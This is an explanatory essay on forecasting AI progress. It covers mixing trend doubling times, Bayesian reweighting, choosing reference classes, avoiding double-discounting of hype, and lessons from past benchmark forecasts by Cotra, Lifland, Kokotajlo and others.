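A forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold can use both. Suppose the best system has a five-hour time horizon, which will double either every seven months or every four. After a year it will be

5 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16 hours, or 5 × 2^(12/4) = 40 hours.

It is better to spread some probability around each of the two trends' results than to average them to 28 hours and give a narrow range around that, because neither trend leads to 28. If the two trends are equally likely, and the measured figure is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the median is 26 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 13 and 52. Cotra used judgment to reach a similar forecast of 24 hours for 2026.

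#### Updating the weights

Bayes' rule shows how a new measurement should change the weights:

new weight on the fast trend = *w*F × *L*F / (*w*F × *L*F + *w*S × *L*S)

Here *w*F and *w*S are the old weights on the fast and slow trends, and *L*F and *L*S are the likelihoods of the measurement under each trend.

GPT-6 Astra, which came out about ten months after Claude Opus 4.5, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. By then the seven-month trend would have reached 13 hours and the four-month trend 28. The measurement is about 1.57 doublings above the slow trend and 0.5 above the fast one. A bell curve with a typical error of one doubling gives likelihoods of 0.116 and 0.352. With equal starting weights, the new weight on the fast trend is

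0.5 × 0.352 / (0.5 × 0.352 + 0.5 × 0.116) ≈ 75%.

The answer depends heavily on how accurate the measurement is:

| Typical error of the measurement | New weight on the fast trend |
|---|---|
| A factor of 1.4 | 99% |
| A factor of 2 | 75% |
| A factor of 4 | 57% |

As Kinniment and colleagues warn, the best models are getting harder to measure, so forecasters should update less on each new result than they did on an equally surprising one in 2024.

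Bayes' rule also compares only the trends the forecaster thought of. The 40-hour result was above both predictions, which suggests that a faster trend is missing. If the forecaster had started with equal weights on three trends, including one with a three-month doubling time, the three-month trend would now have 45% of the weight and the seven-month trend only 14%. Todd says he should have taken further acceleration more seriously.

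### "No change" and old starting points

Assuming that nothing will change is a poor default for something that has been moving quickly for years, although it worked well in the 2022 tournament overall. People still make this assumption without noticing. Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts on Cybench, the test of hacking tasks, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some had not extended the trend and only remarked on how hard the tasks were. Others expected companies to hide high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

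A forecast of no change is even worse if it starts from an old result. Some of Carlini's readers were at least 90% sure that AI's best performance in programming contests would fall in the bottom half of human entrants. Carlini thinks AI had probably passed that level before they answered. Someone who last tried a chatbot in early 2023 could easily make the same mistake. Checking the latest result takes minutes and may improve a forecast more than any statistical correction.

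A related error is to treat a current weakness as permanent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes changing his mind about AI forecasters. A year earlier he had written, probably correctly, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had also suspected that such models might be the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge, but they then began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

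Simple extrapolation did better in this case. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend on ForecastBench and projected a tie in late 2026. That date was probably only a few months too late.

Even so, the claim that AI has caught up is less certain than it sounds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with all date from 2024. It also argues that the statistical method connecting the two becomes less reliable every month. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

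### Choosing comparable cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The forecaster uses the share of those cases that turned out a certain way as a starting estimate, then adjusts it for the details of the present case.

"All AI predictions" is a bad reference class. It contains Herbert Simon's forecasts about chess, hopes for expert systems, promises of driverless cars and estimates of test scores. These came from different people and concerned different methods, and those that failed did so for different reasons. Censoring also distorts the class, because any forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed must have predicted it too early.

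The class also has a misleading reputation. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, ten years after Sotala accepted that it was mistaken.

Forecasters can choose a better reference class by grouping AI systems by method. Expert systems then belong with other hand-written programs, and their failure is less relevant to language models than AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 are.

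Knowing that neural networks tend to improve with scale doesn't show how fast they will improve next year. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a reference class defined by trend, made up of quantities that have grown steadily for years, and has to ask what would stop the growth. Demand for AI has not run out as demand for iPod storage did, but training compute could stop growing for lack of money, so the useful comparisons are with other costly build-outs.

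Suppose the best score on a new software benchmark is 10%, and someone asks whether it will pass 50% within two years. The best scores on MATH, FrontierMath, OSWorld and Cybench were all between 2% and 35% when forecasters began predicting them, and all four passed 50% within two years. Four successes out of four don't justify certainty, so Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, for an estimate of five out of six, or 83%.

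Even that may be too high. The four benchmarks shared many of the same models, so they are not really independent cases. Researchers also tend to choose tests that they expect AI to make progress on. The class would be no help in forecasting a robot that has to tidy any American home, which has more in common with driverless cars.

### Discounting hype only once

Readers had reason to discount dates from AI companies. But when Todd published an article in March 2025 that gave human-level AI a significant chance of arriving by 2030, many of them accused him of falling for the companies' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress.

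An independent forecaster may have already applied the discount. Lifland and colleagues describe how Eli Lifland did so for *AI 2027*. The group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI somewhat stronger than an automated coder. Lifland moved this to 2030 to allow for unforeseen mistakes and obstacles, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. In August 2026 Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, but by a smaller margin, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

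A reader who adds two years to Lifland's date because "these models are always too optimistic" repeats a correction that Lifland has already made. Before adjusting a forecast, a reader should find out whether it is a model's output or someone's final judgment and, if it is a judgment, what adjustments it already includes.

### Different corrections for different forecasts

A forecaster's record on AI capabilities is weak evidence of how well they forecast politics or culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. He also predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. But he expected AI propaganda to surge and the internet to split along ideological lines,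 and he now thinks he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

*AI 2027* shows the same pattern, according to Nardo. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but its forecast that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026 has not come true. Forecasters can't extrapolate a government's decisions from a trend line as they can test scores.

Different kinds of forecast therefore need different corrections:

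| Forecast | Record so far | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Software benchmark, one year ahead | Recent informed forecasts close on average, with misses both ways | Widen the range and move the median little |
| Software benchmark, several years ahead | Often far too low | Extrapolate in log-odds and give real weight to the fast trend |
| Company leader's date for an AI capability | Slightly too early in 2025 and 2026 | Add months |
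| Wide use of systems whose failures can kill | Years too early | Allow years for testing and approval |
| AI companies' revenue | Usually too low | Start from current revenue and allow for faster growth |
| National output and employment | Forecasts of little effect right so far | Don't infer large effects from test scores alone |

The correction should also depend on how far ahead the forecast extends. In the example above, the four-month trend is ahead of the seven-month trend by a factor of 1.25 after three months, 2.4 after one year and 14.5 after three years. Adding the same number of years to every forecast can't correct all of these errors. If progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, as the AI Futures Project estimated for *AI 2027* in July 2026, then something expected in 12 months takes 16, and something expected in 36 months takes 48.

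A good record on short forecasts is weak evidence about long ones. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that closed within a year and those that took about two, but that is a small range. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people's accuracy on the 2022 tournament's early questions was almost unrelated to their views on risks up to 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on the arrival of human-level AI, a vaguer and more distant target.

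### Is AI always faster than expected?

Moving every forecast earlier after several years of underestimates would repeat the mistake of the slower-than-expected rule. Both adjust everyone's forecasts for one group's past error.

The two best-known benchmark surveys allow a test. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters were much too low on MATH and MMLU, by an average of 1.19 in log-odds. Suppose someone had learned from this and raised the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 by the same amount:

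| Benchmark | Median forecast | Raised forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |

The correction would have helped a great deal on Cybench and slightly on OSWorld, but it would have made the FrontierMath forecast much worse. The average error would have grown from 10 percentage points to 14. Even correcting for the survey's own bias, by raising all four forecasts by their average error in log-odds, would have cut the typical miss by only 3%, and nobody could have known that average beforehand. No single shift could have fixed the errors because some forecasts were too high and others too low.

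The opposite rule would have worked much better for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose forecasts for FrontierMath in 2030 had already proved too low by 2026. But someone choosing between the rules in 2025 could not have known which group would need correcting.

Enthusiasts have made the opposite error of overestimating progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) recalled having thought it plausible that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August 2025. METR first estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2.3 hours, and later raised the estimate to 3.6. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but without the large jumps that had seemed possible.

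AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a similar result for three of the project's staff, who all finished in the top 41 of the 413 people in the AI Digest survey. Their weakest forecasts relative to other forecasters' were on SWE-bench Verified for Jonas Vollmer and on RE-Bench, the machine learning test, for Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo. In each case they had predicted too much progress.

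Researchers have also been right for long periods. Asterisk found that, of the milestones that could be checked by 2023, only one fell outside the 2016 survey's 90% ranges. Researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

Correcting a forecast for the forecaster's last mistake can move it in the wrong direction, as Cotra's record shows. Cotra felt that earlier forecasts had underestimated benchmark results. Cotra then overestimated most benchmark results for 2025 and underestimated time horizons for 2026. Correcting for the previous error each time would have raised the 2025 forecasts, most of which were already too high, and lowered the 2026 time horizon forecast, which was already too low.

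### Reasons to keep some caution

A forecaster who rejects both rules should still take the outside view, which means starting from what usually happens in similar cases rather than from a detailed story about this one. A trend measured on programming tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

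METR's time horizons may also have a bias that can't be tested with the data METR has published. ErnestScribbler's checks barely changed the doubling time of the horizons, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the real trend could be different.

Time horizons may also become less informative as they lengthen. Cotra points out that a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks, much like a test made up of a hundred simple sums. If so, an AI that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length. But dividing up a large project is difficult, and Cotra doubts that this approach will fully succeed. This uncertainty is a reason to widen a forecast's range of dates, but it doesn't favor later dates over earlier ones.

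Forecasters can express caution more usefully by changing their probabilities than by adding a fixed delay. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's coauthors, thought their model was too confident in giving a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowered these figures to 60% and 80%, which still leaves a good chance of arrival by 2030 but nearly doubles the chance of a wait beyond January 2035.

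A forecaster can do the same with the mixed trends. Suppose the starting time horizon is 40 hours, with 75% of the weight on doubling every four months and 25% on doubling every seven. The median forecast for a year later is about 260 hours, and the chance of passing 100 hours is 88%. Moving a tenth of the total weight to a stall, in which the time horizon stays at 40 hours, lowers the median only to about 230 hours and lowers the chance of passing 100 hours to 80%.
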